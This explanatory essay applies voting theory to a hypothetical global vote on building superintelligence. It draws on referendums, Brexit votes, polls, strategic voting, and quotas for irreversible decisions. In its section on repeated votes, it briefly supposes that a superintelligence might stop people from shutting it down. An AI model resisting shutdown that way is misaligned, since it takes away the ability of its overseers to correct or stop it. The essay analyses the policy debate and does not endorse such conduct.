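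Nurmi concludes that referendums should preferably offer two options. With two options, plurality, runoffs and one-against-one votes all give the same result, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. He adds that a referendum suits only questions that divide naturally in two. The choice about superintelligence doesn't obviously divide that way. In the three-bloc example, each of the four options wins at least one of the six possible two-way ballots, so limiting the ballot to two options would give even more power to whoever chose them.

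### Sweden's three lines

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Voters could choose among three proposals, called lines:

| Line | Main content | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run at most 12 reactors, then phase out nuclear power as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with measures that included energy saving and public ownership of large power plants | 39.1% |
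| 3 | Stop expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

The other 3.3% handed in blank ballots.

All three lines promised an eventual end to nuclear power. Voters who wanted to keep it permanently, or to build more than the 12 reactors already working or planned, had no line to vote for. About 97% of voters chose a phase-out, but their only other choice was a blank vote.

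The organisers had also split one option in two. Lines 1 and 2 had the same policy on reactors, and the Moderates, a conservative party, backed a separate line mainly because they wouldn't accept the public ownership in Line 2. Together the two lines won 58%, but Line 3, the fastest phase-out, came within half a percentage point of first place. With slightly more support, it would have come first even though most voters had chosen to run more reactors for longer.

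The split didn't change which line came first. Line 2 would probably also have won head-to-head votes, since most Line 1 voters presumably preferred it to closing the reactors within ten years. But this is an inference, because the ballot didn't record second choices.

The referendum was advisory, and politicians had to decide what it meant. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. By then Sweden had closed only two of its 12, and that year Parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

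### Adding answers together

In the three-bloc example, 30% of voters put build first, 36% put conditional first and 34% put never first. A newspaper could truthfully report that 70% say "not now", by counting the conditional bloc with the never bloc, or that 66% say "not never", by counting it with the build bloc.

The 70% total correctly shows that building now isn't most voters' first choice, but not that they would support any particular alternative. Conditional permission would beat build 70–30, whereas a permanent ban, which has almost as many first choices, would lose to build 34–66.

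This could mislead an organiser who took the 70% at face value and held two votes, the first on "now" or "not now" and the second among the remaining three options. "Never" would win the second vote, since 64% rank it above both "conditional" and "delay". Voters who expected this would treat the first vote as a choice between "now" and "never", and "now" would win it 66–34.

### The 64% against superhuman AI

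The best-known poll on superintelligence appeared alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute published the results while it was campaigning for conditional permission.

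The interviewers described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks, a point more likely to encourage caution.

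Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights that 64% think superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split. (The institute donates to the news site's publisher.) With the other groups from the full report, the answers were:

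| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows add up to 64% against building superintelligence now, at least under present conditions. The last three add up to 66% against ruling it out permanently, so the real poll supports two opposite headlines, much as the invented electorate does.

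The institute's press release went further, with Hardin citing the entire 64% as support for the view that superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the 64% includes people who answered "never", who would oppose development even after scientists agreed. The release also quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes the about 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Those people would probably vote for build on the four-option ballot.

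Conditional permission led a permanent ban by only four points, slightly more than the sampling error for such a difference (about 3.5 points). If the pollster had split the conditional answer into two versions of similar popularity, a permanent ban would have been the most common answer by a wide margin.

The poll is also weak evidence against a majority cycle among the American public. A permanent ban would need a little over 48 of the 96 points in the table to beat conditional permission. The "never" group supplies 30, so more than half of the people in the last two rows would have to prefer a permanent ban to conditional permission. Some might, for the build bloc's reasons, but it seems unlikely that most would, since they chose neither form of prohibition. This is a guess, because respondents didn't give second choices.

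Other questions in the same poll let people support more than one approach. In one set, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Someone can consistently support both if they want a pause followed by slow development, or find either acceptable. But a ballot that allowed only one choice would divide these people, and the poll doesn't show how many would choose each option.

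### Several policies in one question

Bundling also hides preferences, because voters give one answer to a whole package. Suppose a bill would permanently ban superintelligence and also create a strong safety regulator for weaker AI. If the choice were only between the ban and building, the invented electorate would choose building 66–34. But if half the conditional bloc wanted the regulator enough to accept the ban as well, the bill would pass 52–48. Campaigners could then announce majority support for a bill that bans superintelligence, even though most voters would reject the ban by itself.

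In the extreme case, a package can win even if every part of it would lose. Nurmi describes this as Ostrogorski's paradox, using two parties and several issues. It works equally well with a bill in three parts and an invented group of voters:

| Share of voters | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Pause on other advanced AI | New federal department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | For | For | Against |
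| 20% | For | Against | For |
| 20% | Against | For | For |
| 40% | Against | Against | Against |

Each part has only 40% support. But if people vote for a bill when they like most of it, the whole bill passes 60–40.

The real bill by Sanders and Casar has all three parts. As Cappelletti reports, it would also require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced AI systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, thirteen days before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. Its headline figure covers at least two policies, a pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence.

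The 68% support is evidence that the combination was popular, but not that 68% wanted a permanent ban. Some supporters may have cared mainly about the pause, and others might have preferred a ban that could end once superintelligence was safe. A pollster could separate these groups by asking about the whole bill and each part, varying the question order between respondents.

### Similar numbers, different questions

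Several other polls have asked Americans about AI, but most of their questions don't match the four options, so their percentages are hard to compare.

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 27% considered the pace about right and 8% too slow. The Future of Life Institute's figure was also 64%, but the AP-NORC question was about the pace of AI in general, so a person who answered "too fast" could support any of the three prohibitions, or building with somewhat stricter regulation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, explains that the sample came from a panel recruited by probability sampling, which is a strength, and gives a margin of error of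 2.9 points.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, summarized its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This can be consistent with the 68% support for the Sanders-Casar package, because "stop" can mean permanently ending all AI development, while the bill would permanently prohibit only superintelligence. A person could want slower progress on AI, a temporary pause on the most advanced systems and a permanent ban on superintelligence without contradiction.

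Bryson Gillette ran another poll, of 1,000 registered voters, at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. This doesn't necessarily mean opposition had fallen from 64% a year earlier, because the earlier poll covered all adults and offered conditional permission as an option. The later question also specified companies, so someone who would trust only a government or an international project to build it might have answered "oppose".

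The list of answers can also omit the one some people would give. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which about 80% favoured a careful approach to developing AI, to manage the risks, and about 20% favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Under both answers, development continues. A supporter of a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably choose the careful approach, and so might a supporter of building it under ordinary regulation.

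An older poll gives some idea of how much wording matters. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about an open letter's recent proposal to pause certain kinds of AI research. YouGov had found 58–61% support for a pause and 19–23% opposition, depending on the wording. One YouGov version told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral question, which mentioned that "some" had signed and others disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

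The new wording may explain the drop of 7–10 points, but Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents from a different online pool, and one YouGov version that included a counterargument still found 60% support. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even with the more neutral question. Grouping the answers differently can matter more. In the 2025 poll on superhuman AI, 30% wanted a permanent ban, while 64% wanted some kind of prohibition.

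### Twelve Brexit votes and no majority

A ballot can include every option and still fail to produce a decision if people vote on each one separately. This happened in the British House of Commons in spring 2019. MPs had twice rejected the deal that Theresa May's government had negotiated for leaving the European Union, so they organised votes to find out what they would accept instead.

On 27 March, each MP received a ballot paper with eight options and could vote yes or no to each. All eight failed. Leaving without a deal lost 400–160. Two days later, the House rejected the main part of the government's deal for a third time, by 344 votes to 286. On 1 April, MPs voted in the same way on four options:

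| Option | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| Referendum on any deal | 280 | 292 |
| Common Market 2.0, with membership of the single market as well as a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
| Seek more time and, failing that, let MPs choose between no deal and cancelling Brexit | 191 | 292 |

The option with the most yes votes didn't come closest to passing, because MPs could vote on some options and abstain on others.

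An MP's "no" could depend on which alternative they had in mind, so the votes don't show that the House opposed everything. One MP might vote against the customs union because they preferred leaving without a deal, and another because they preferred a referendum. In Bern, by contrast, voters compared each pay reform with a stated alternative, the status quo.

In the invented electorate, the result depends on which options voters count as acceptable, even when their rankings stay the same. If voters say yes only to their first choice, all four options fail, with 36% for conditional, 34% for never, 30% for build and nobody for delay. If they say yes to their top two, conditional passes with 70% and never with 64%.

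If all four options failed today, building would continue by default, even though most voters had just rejected it. The Commons faced a similar problem when Britain was due to leave the EU without a deal on 12 April. MPs had rejected leaving without a deal by a larger margin than any option on the 1 April ballot, and they avoided it only because the EU agreed to postpone the date.

The votes don't show whether the House had a Condorcet winner. Either the customs union or a referendum might have beaten every other option one-against-one, but yes-or-no answers don't show which of two rejected options an MP preferred. MPs could have found out by ranking the options, including leaving without a deal, on a single ballot.

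## When does it pay to vote against one's own ranking?

A ranked ballot would have shown what the MPs wanted only if they had voted sincerely, that is, according to their true rankings. Strategic voting means departing from one's true ranking to get a better final result. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost any rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards strategic voting.

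Their theorem covers rules that take every voter's ranking and return a winner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Resoluteness: the rule always picks exactly one winner.
- Range: at least three different options can win, each under some profile.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
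- Strategy-proofness: no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Formally, let f(P) be the winner under profile P, in which voter i's ranking is sincere, and let P′ differ from P only in i's ballot. Then f(P′) ≻<sub>i</sub> f(P) never holds.

A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters. Majority voting between two options is also strategy-proof, but it fails the range condition. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Having voters grade the options instead of ranking them doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's original result also covers graded ballots. A voter's best graded ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote.

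### The link to Arrow's theorem

Demuynck (2026) uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to answer those who hope to avoid Arrow's result by choosing only a winner instead of ranking every option.

We can derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. Given a resolute, strategy-proof rule under which any of three or more options can win, we use it to build a collective ranking. To compare "never" with "build", we move those two to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. We do the same for every other pair.

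The resulting ranking satisfies independence. Otherwise, rearranging the options below never and build could switch the winner between them, and a voter would sometimes gain by submitting a false order. The ranking also satisfies weak Pareto, because under such a rule an option that everyone ranks first must win. A slightly longer argument shows that the ranking can't be circular. By Arrow's theorem, it therefore has a dictator, who also gets their favourite every time under the original rule.

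The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule of this kind can be manipulated under at least one profile. Such profiles may be rare, but opportunities for manipulation are easy to find in the three-bloc example. Because the theorem concerns a single voter, each bloc here counts as one voter with 30, 34 or 36 votes.

### Giving up on a favourite

Under plurality, conditional beats never by two points if everyone votes sincerely. The build bloc can't elect its favourite, but if all its members vote for never, that option beats conditional 64–36 and they get their second choice instead of their third. A switch by slightly more than 2% of the electorate, or about one build supporter in fifteen, would be enough to change the winner.

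That leaves the conditional bloc with its worst outcome, so it has a reason to offer the build bloc a deal. If it promised to vote for build, and the build bloc went back to doing the same, build would win 66–34, which both blocs prefer to a permanent ban. The never bloc could then offer its votes to conditional permission, which would win 70–30 with the conditional bloc's support. The build bloc could break up that deal by offering to support never. The majority cycle therefore reappears as a series of deals, each of which some majority would rather replace.

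### Burying a rival

Under the Borda count, a bloc can gain by ranking a strong rival below its place in the bloc's true ranking. The never bloc's true ranking is never, conditional, delay, build. The second column of figures gives the totals if it instead submits never, delay, build, conditional. The third gives the totals if the conditional bloc responds by ranking delay first and conditional second.

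| Option | Everyone sincere | Never bloc strategic | Both blocs strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 206 | 138 | 102 |
| Never | 162 | 162 | 162 |
| Build | 126 | 160 | 160 |
| Delay | 106 | 140 | 176 |

The never option wins in the second column without gaining a point, because the never bloc has taken 68 points away from conditional. Half of those points go to build, which ends up only two points behind never. If slightly more than 2% of the electorate, all from the conditional bloc, ranked build above delay, build would win, and the never bloc would have elected the option it fears most. Some conditional voters might sincerely rank build above delay, since people who want superintelligence eventually can disagree about whether a delay is worth having.

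The bloc could reduce this risk by dividing its ballots. If members making up 23% of the electorate submitted the false ranking and the bloc's other members, 11% of the electorate, ranked the options never, delay, conditional, build, then build and conditional would both finish on 149 points, and never would lead by 13. But someone would have to tell each member which ballot to submit.

The last column is worse for nearly everyone. Once the never bloc has buried conditional permission, the conditional bloc can't make it win, so the conditional bloc's best reply is to rank delay first. Delay then wins, although every voter prefers conditional permission. The never bloc gets its third choice, when sincere voting would have given it its second.

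### Rules that elect Condorcet winners

One might hope to do better with a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Sincere ballots in the three-bloc example don't produce one, so such a rule needs some other way to choose. Whatever it chooses, one of the blocs can create a Condorcet winner that it likes better by moving a single option to the top of its ballot:

| Winner with sincere ballots | Bloc that can gain | Option it moves to first place | New Condorcet winner |
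|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Build | Never | Never |
| Never | Conditional | Build | Build |
| Build | Never | Conditional | Conditional |
| Delay | Never | Conditional | Conditional |

Ranked pairs picks *conditional*, so the first row applies. If the build bloc ranks *never* above *build*, then *never* beats each of the other options 64–36. The table amounts to a proof that no resolute rule of this type is strategy-proof. If we shrink each bloc to one person with one vote, every head-to-head contest has the same winner, so a single voter can manipulate the outcome.

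Instant runoff doesn't always elect Condorcet winners, but it has a similar weakness. If everyone votes sincerely, "never" wins. If slightly more than 3% of the electorate, all from the "conditional" bloc, rank "build" first instead, "conditional" is eliminated before the last round and "build" beats "never" 66–34.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that if preferences are single-peaked and the median favourite wins, no voter can gain by misreporting their favourite. Suppose the options lie on a line in the order never, conditional, delay, build. The median favourite in the invented electorate is conditional. A supporter of never is already on the restrictive side of the median, and could change the result only by claiming a favourite on the other side, which would move the result further from never. The build bloc's real ranking doesn't fit the line, however, so it can gain by misreporting. If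 its members claim that never is their favourite, 64% of the declared favourites are for never, which makes it the winner.

### Conditions that nobody can meet, or that everybody can

The people who draft the options can also act strategically, and conditional permission gives them the most room to do so. It amounts to a permanent ban if nobody can ever meet the conditions, and to permission to build if the conditions require nothing.

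If building continues by default and the conference votes on one proposal, the hypothetical electorate accepts conditional permission but not an outright ban. The never bloc could therefore get its ban by writing conditions that are impossible to meet, if the conditional bloc didn't notice. Supporters of building could likewise write conditions that current laboratories already meet, and 70% of voters would approve a prohibition that would end immediately.

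Government lawyers would probably spot a plainly impossible condition, but they would have more trouble when nobody knows whether a condition can be met. Suppose a voter in the conditional bloc values a permanent ban at 0, building now at 50, and a prohibition that eventually lifts at 100. Going by expected value, this voter should prefer conditional permission to building now only if the conditions have more than a 50% chance of being met. Two voters with the same goals could therefore rank the options differently because one is more optimistic about safety research.

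*Debating Superintelligence* (2026), a DebateUS guide for student debaters, argues that the Statement on Superintelligence "functionally encodes a permanent ban" because both of its conditions for lifting the prohibition may be impossible to satisfy. Scientists might be unable to agree that superintelligence is controllable until someone builds it, which the prohibition forbids. The public might never accept it either, the guide argues, since opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted for decades despite scientific consensus that they are safe.

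Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the first of these arguments in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball said that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a controlled setting to learn whether it was safe, and that if only an approved group could do that, its monopoly might itself be dangerous. He added that aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that a plane's parts meet specific standards, not to prove that the plane will never crash.

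Tegmark replied that other industries already meet demanding conditions. Drug companies run clinical trials, and by his account a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years. On this view, the condition requires a low enough estimate of risk, which is easier to provide than proof of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, similarly writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks people could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

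This answers the claim that the condition is impossible by definition. It doesn't show that anyone will meet it, and Tegmark acknowledges in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that whether superintelligence could satisfy agreed safety standards "remains controversial". A reactor designer can also test components and study earlier reactors, but Ball objects that we may not be able to learn enough about a superintelligence from anything less capable. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would at least leave some room to find out, because it preserves access to current AI and directs its restrictions at research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines enforcement.

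A condition that required consensus could keep a prohibition in force long after someone had found a safe method, because consensus can take decades to form. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but a scientific consensus on global warming took most of a century to form. Ajeya Cotra suggests, however, that rapid progress in AI could also speed up scientific consensus on its risks.

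Accusations that the Statement's conditions are empty are much harder to find. The closest is a reassurance from Mowshowitz. He argued that the Statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development until then. This falls well short of calling the conditions empty, because a prohibition can have strict conditions even if it doesn't yet stop anything.

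Ball illustrated how a condition could block nothing or block too much, depending on who voted and on what question. If the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he expected it to vote 0–9 every time and block nothing. If a panel of union representatives and other interest groups decided whether a model might cost jobs or be dangerous, it might reject a model that was good for society. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government.

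Tegmark also defended the Statement's vagueness as "not a bug, but a feature". The Statement was meant to show that people wanted some restriction, so that experts could work out the details once there was political will. Vagueness makes sense in a petition, but on a ballot it would leave voters to guess whether they were choosing something close to build or close to never, and it would give much of the power to decide to the people who later filled in the details.

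The clause that made the Statement conditional lost it some goodwill. Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that he objected to the requirement to prove safety first, and would have "remained silent" if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the clause was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball. Ball's remark resembles the build bloc's preference for never over conditional, but it is about which statement he would have opposed in public. He may have thought that governments were less likely to act on a flat "never". Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

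### Who could manage it

To gain from a false ballot, a voter has to know roughly how others will vote and work out which false ranking would help. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that under some rules, finding such a ranking can be so hard that even a computer may be unable to do it in a reasonable time. That protects elections with many candidates, but with four options a voter has only 23 false rankings to try.

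Coordination is a bigger obstacle, and it gets harder as the electorate grows. If 190 governments had one vote each, the build, never and conditional blocs would have about 57, 65 and 68 members. Four build governments could then give the never bloc a plurality by voting with it, and so small a group could easily coordinate. In a referendum with five billion voters, more than 100 million build supporters would have to switch, though parties can help by recommending a ranking, as they did in Bern.

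Governments also reveal much about their preferences through speeches, negotiations and recorded votes. Belgium's support for deferring the vote on cloning, even though its own draft was under consideration, suggests that diplomats already consider more than their first choices. But a declared position can be strategic. A never-bloc government that planned to bury conditional permission in a Borda count would want to keep this secret, since the conditional bloc could defeat the plan by switching to delay.

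### When a strategic vote is a compromise

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some strategic voting is harmless. In what they call sincere manipulation, a voter supports a compromise that they prefer to the option that would otherwise win. Their example is Ralph Nader's supporters in 2000 who voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. The build bloc does the same when it votes for never under plurality, which is open only to this kind of manipulation. The never bloc's Borda ballot is insincere because it ranks building now above conditional permission, an order none of its members hold.

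Strategic voting can even correct a fault in the voting rule. Suppose 42% of voters rank never first, 38% rank build first and 20% rank conditional first, and both of the larger groups rank conditional second. If everyone votes sincerely under plurality rule, never wins, although 58% of voters prefer conditional to never. If the build supporters vote for conditional instead, it wins 58–42. Conditional is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it would beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote.

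In the three-bloc example, the compromise is less attractive. The build bloc's switch produces a permanent ban, which the conditional bloc ranks last and which 66% of voters like less than building now. The published count would also mislead people by showing 64% voting for a permanent ban when only 34% ranked it first. Almost half of the ban's votes would come from people who wanted to build superintelligence immediately.

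## What changes when one option is to decide again later?

A ten-year delay is followed by another vote, so a voter who chooses delay also accepts whatever that vote decides. Where a voter ranks delay should therefore depend on how they expect the next vote to turn out. Everyone in the invented electorate ranks delay immediately below conditional permission, as if it were a final outcome.

Suppose each bloc cares mainly about where the process ends. Its ranking of build, conditional and never then determines what it thinks of delay:

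| Expected result of the next vote | Delay against building now | Delay against a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Delay wins 70–30 | Delay wins 66–34 |
| Conditional | Delay wins 70–30 | Ban wins 64–36 |
| Never | Build wins 66–34 | Almost no difference |

The first row applies if the never and conditional blocs would rather see superintelligence built later than now, and the build bloc would rather wait ten years than give it up. The rankings used so far match the second row, where delay is a slower route to conditional permission.

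A change in forecasts can therefore reverse a majority even if nobody's goals change. Supporters of building could defeat delay by convincing the conditional bloc that a halt would never end. They could cite Bostrom's warning that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". If the same voters would choose delay again every ten years, the delay would amount to a permanent ban.

### Votes that only one side has to win once

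Building may be impossible to undo. A superintelligence might be able to stop people from shutting it down, and even a harmless one would leave behind copies and the knowledge of how to make more. But later voters can end a ban, even one meant to be permanent. Sweden's Parliament, for example, voted to allow new reactors thirty years after a referendum in which every option included phasing out nuclear power.

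In practice, a ban also leads to a series of votes, because someone can always propose repealing it. Opponents of building superintelligence have to win every one of these votes to prevent it.

Suppose each vote has the same chance p of approving building, whatever happened in the earlier votes. The chance that no vote has approved it after n attempts is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is 10%, this is 35% after ten votes. If p is 2%, it is 82% after ten votes and 36% after fifty. For any fixed p above zero, it approaches zero as the number of votes grows. The length of each halt also matters, since ten votes take a century if each halt lasts ten years but a decade if each lasts one.

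A ban could survive indefinitely if the chance of approval fell quickly enough. If that chance started at 10% and halved after every refusal, the probability that no vote ever approved building would be about 81%.

Real votes wouldn't be independent, because many of the same people or governments would take part each time. Suppose there is an even chance that the electorate will never approve building and an even chance that it has a 20% chance of approving it in each vote. The chance of approval in the first vote is still 10%, but the chance that building remains unapproved after ten votes is now 55%, compared with 35% if the votes were independent. Ten refusals would also raise the probability that the electorate will never approve building from 50% to 90%, and lower the chance of approval in the eleventh vote to about 2%.

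If the votes were perfectly correlated, the first would settle all the later ones, and the chance that superintelligence remains unbuilt would stay at 90%. Correlation therefore makes a ban more likely to last if the average chance of approval stays the same. It doesn't protect the ban against a lasting change in that average, which could happen if safety research succeeds or voters tire of waiting.

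Bostrom describes how repeated decisions could instead postpone building indefinitely. Someone who has resolved to swim may hesitate at the edge of cold water, decide not to go in yet, and decide the same a minute later. Voters who give too much weight to immediate danger could treat each launch date the same way. Or the people in power might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if one international body has broad discretion over timing. A worldwide vote would probably need such a body.

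### Should building need more than a simple majority?

Raising the quota, the share of votes that building needs to defeat a ban, can protect an irreversible decision from temporary swings in opinion. Suppose support for building averages 45% and varies randomly between votes, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Under simple majority rule, each vote has a 16% chance of approving building, and the chance of ten refusals in a row is 18%. With a 60% quota, the chance of ten refusals in a row is about 99%.

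If average support later rose to 55%, each vote would again have a 16% chance of meeting the 60% quota. A quota therefore protects well against random swings but much less against a real change of opinion. That seems desirable if the aim is to avoid building by accident, but it might not satisfy someone who wants a permanent ban.

A high quota favours one side, even if people call it a safeguard. In the three-bloc example, 66% prefer building to a permanent ban, so a two-thirds quota would let the other 34% keep the ban.

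Voters can revisit a mistaken refusal to build superintelligence, but they may be unable to revisit a mistaken approval. This is the usual argument for waiting, but waiting is irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes, or roughly 620 million in ten years. Not all of those deaths count against delay, because superintelligence might fail to prevent them or might kill everyone. Still, a voter who expects it to cure ageing has a reason to reject the claim that refusal only postpones the benefits.

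The two-thirds quota also has to apply to building itself, not to every change. While building continues by default, requiring two thirds for every change would make a ban harder to adopt. If 51% could adopt a ban that only two thirds could lift, a small majority today would bind much larger majorities later.

People may also choose quotas badly even before they know which side they will be on. In an experiment reported in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, groups of five chose a voting rule before learning how much each member would gain or lose from a proposed change. When efficiency required a rule that protected a minority, participants tended to choose more balanced rules, which protected the minority too little and caused substantial losses.

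### Learning by waiting

The size of the gains and losses gives one way to choose a quota. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, model a group that votes on an irreversible project. In the simplest version, the group votes only once. The quota that maximises average welfare is then

L / (L + G),

where L is what an opponent expects to lose from the project and G is what a supporter expects to gain, provided this is at least a simple majority. If opponents expect to lose 7 for every 3 that supporters expect to gain, the quota should be 70%. If the two amounts are equal, a simple majority is best.

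For superintelligence, the disagreement then becomes mostly about the values of L and G. Bostrom's lifespans would make L, the possible loss, 40 years and G, the possible gain, 1,360 years, which gives no reason for a higher quota. Someone who thinks extinction would also destroy the prospects of many future generations would use a much larger L. The model assumes that some people gain while others lose, but superintelligence might kill or save nearly everyone together.

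The main version of the model adds a second vote if the group rejects the project the first time. By then, voters have learned more about how the project would affect them. Every voter has some chance of benefiting in each period. At the first vote, voters know whether they would benefit now but not whether they would benefit later.

Suppose the project takes 0.8 from everyone in each of two periods and gives 1 to each person who benefits in that period. Each person has an even chance of benefiting in any period. If the project is approved now, someone who benefits now gains 0.2 immediately and expects to lose 0.3 later, an expected total loss of 0.1. Waiting is worse for them, at about −0.15, because a large group that decides by simple majority has about an even chance of approving the project at the second vote. They therefore vote for a project that they expect to harm them, because they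 might get it later anyway without the immediate gain.

The opposite mistake happens with good projects. If the cost is 0.2, someone who doesn't benefit now would still gain 0.1 overall from approving the project at once. But waiting is worth about 0.15 to them, because the group may approve the project later, when they might benefit, so they vote no.

A high quota makes approval in the second vote unlikely, so waiting is worth almost nothing. The first voter then rejects the bad project, and the second voter accepts the good one. Messner and Polborn study a symmetric case with an even chance of benefiting and all costs between 0 and 1 equally likely. They find that the best quota is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, and that simple majority is the worst of the rules they compare, worse even than unanimity. For groups of more than five people, the option to wait lowers average welfare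 even with the best quota, which cannot happen to a person deciding alone.

Governments could make the first mistake with superintelligence. A government that expected others to approve building in ten years might support building now, while it was ahead, even if it thought the world would be better off without superintelligence.

Two of Messner and Polborn's extensions weaken the case for using their model to defend a special quota for building. If the group may be able to reverse the project, the best quota doesn't fall. It stays between 7/11 and three quarters, partly because ending the project now requires the same quota. So irreversibility isn't what makes a high quota desirable in this model. If the two votes can have different quotas, the best first quota is close to a simple majority in a large electorate, and the best second quota is at least 7/11. The high second quota is enough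 to stop people from basing their first vote on the hope or fear of later approval. This is an argument against requiring two thirds for building in the first vote and a simple majority after a delay.

The model fits superintelligence in that the decision may be irreversible and people can learn while they wait. Its voters can't bind a later electorate, which is realistic for governments. But it assumes that preferences at the second vote are unrelated to preferences at the first. The more strongly the two are correlated, the closer the best quota gets to a simple majority, so the result matters less if most people already have firm views. Correlation between different voters' preferences, however, strengthens the case for a higher quota. The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the losses could be, but much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over their size.

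### Learning by trying

In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2009) models a group that learns nothing by waiting. The group repeatedly chooses between a safe policy, which pays everyone the same amount, and a risky one, which is good for some people and worthless for others. Under the risky policy, the winners receive payments at random times, and each learns that they are a winner from their first payment. People who have not yet been paid gradually become more pessimistic. The group can return to the safe policy at any time.

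A voter in this group faces two dangers that someone deciding alone wouldn't. If most voters turn out to gain from the risky policy, they can keep it and trap the losers in it. If too few gain, the others can end it and deprive the winners of its benefits. Both dangers make voters less willing to experiment, so a group that decides by simple majority stops experimenting earlier than would maximise total welfare.

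In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, a risky policy gives the people it benefits an average payoff ten times that of the safe policy. Someone deciding alone would keep trying the risky policy until their chance of benefiting fell to 1%. A very large electorate would stop at about 10%, below which the risky policy's immediate expected payoff is lower than the safe one's. Each voter has so little control over later decisions that they gain almost nothing from what they learn.

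No fixed quota is always best here, because raising the quota reduces the risk that losers get trapped but increases the risk that winners lose a policy that benefits them. A quota that rises on a schedule can solve this problem. The group can start the experiment with little support but needs more and more votes to continue it, since a good policy should produce more known winners over time.

*Collective experimentation* tested a simple model of this kind in the laboratory and found that simple majority did better than the rule that theory predicted would be optimal, which prevented voting partway through the experiment. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, a later theoretical paper by Bowen and Anesi, finds that veto rights make good experimentation harder, but that enough redistribution can overcome the problem. By analogy, countries with a veto over superintelligence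 might agree to test it if they were promised a share of the benefits.

Strulovici's main assumptions fit superintelligence badly. People can learn about superintelligence by studying weaker systems, and once they build it, they may be unable to return to the safe policy. The most important news might also be a disaster, whereas the basic model includes only good news. When bad news can arrive suddenly, Strulovici finds that a group may experiment for too long as well as too briefly.

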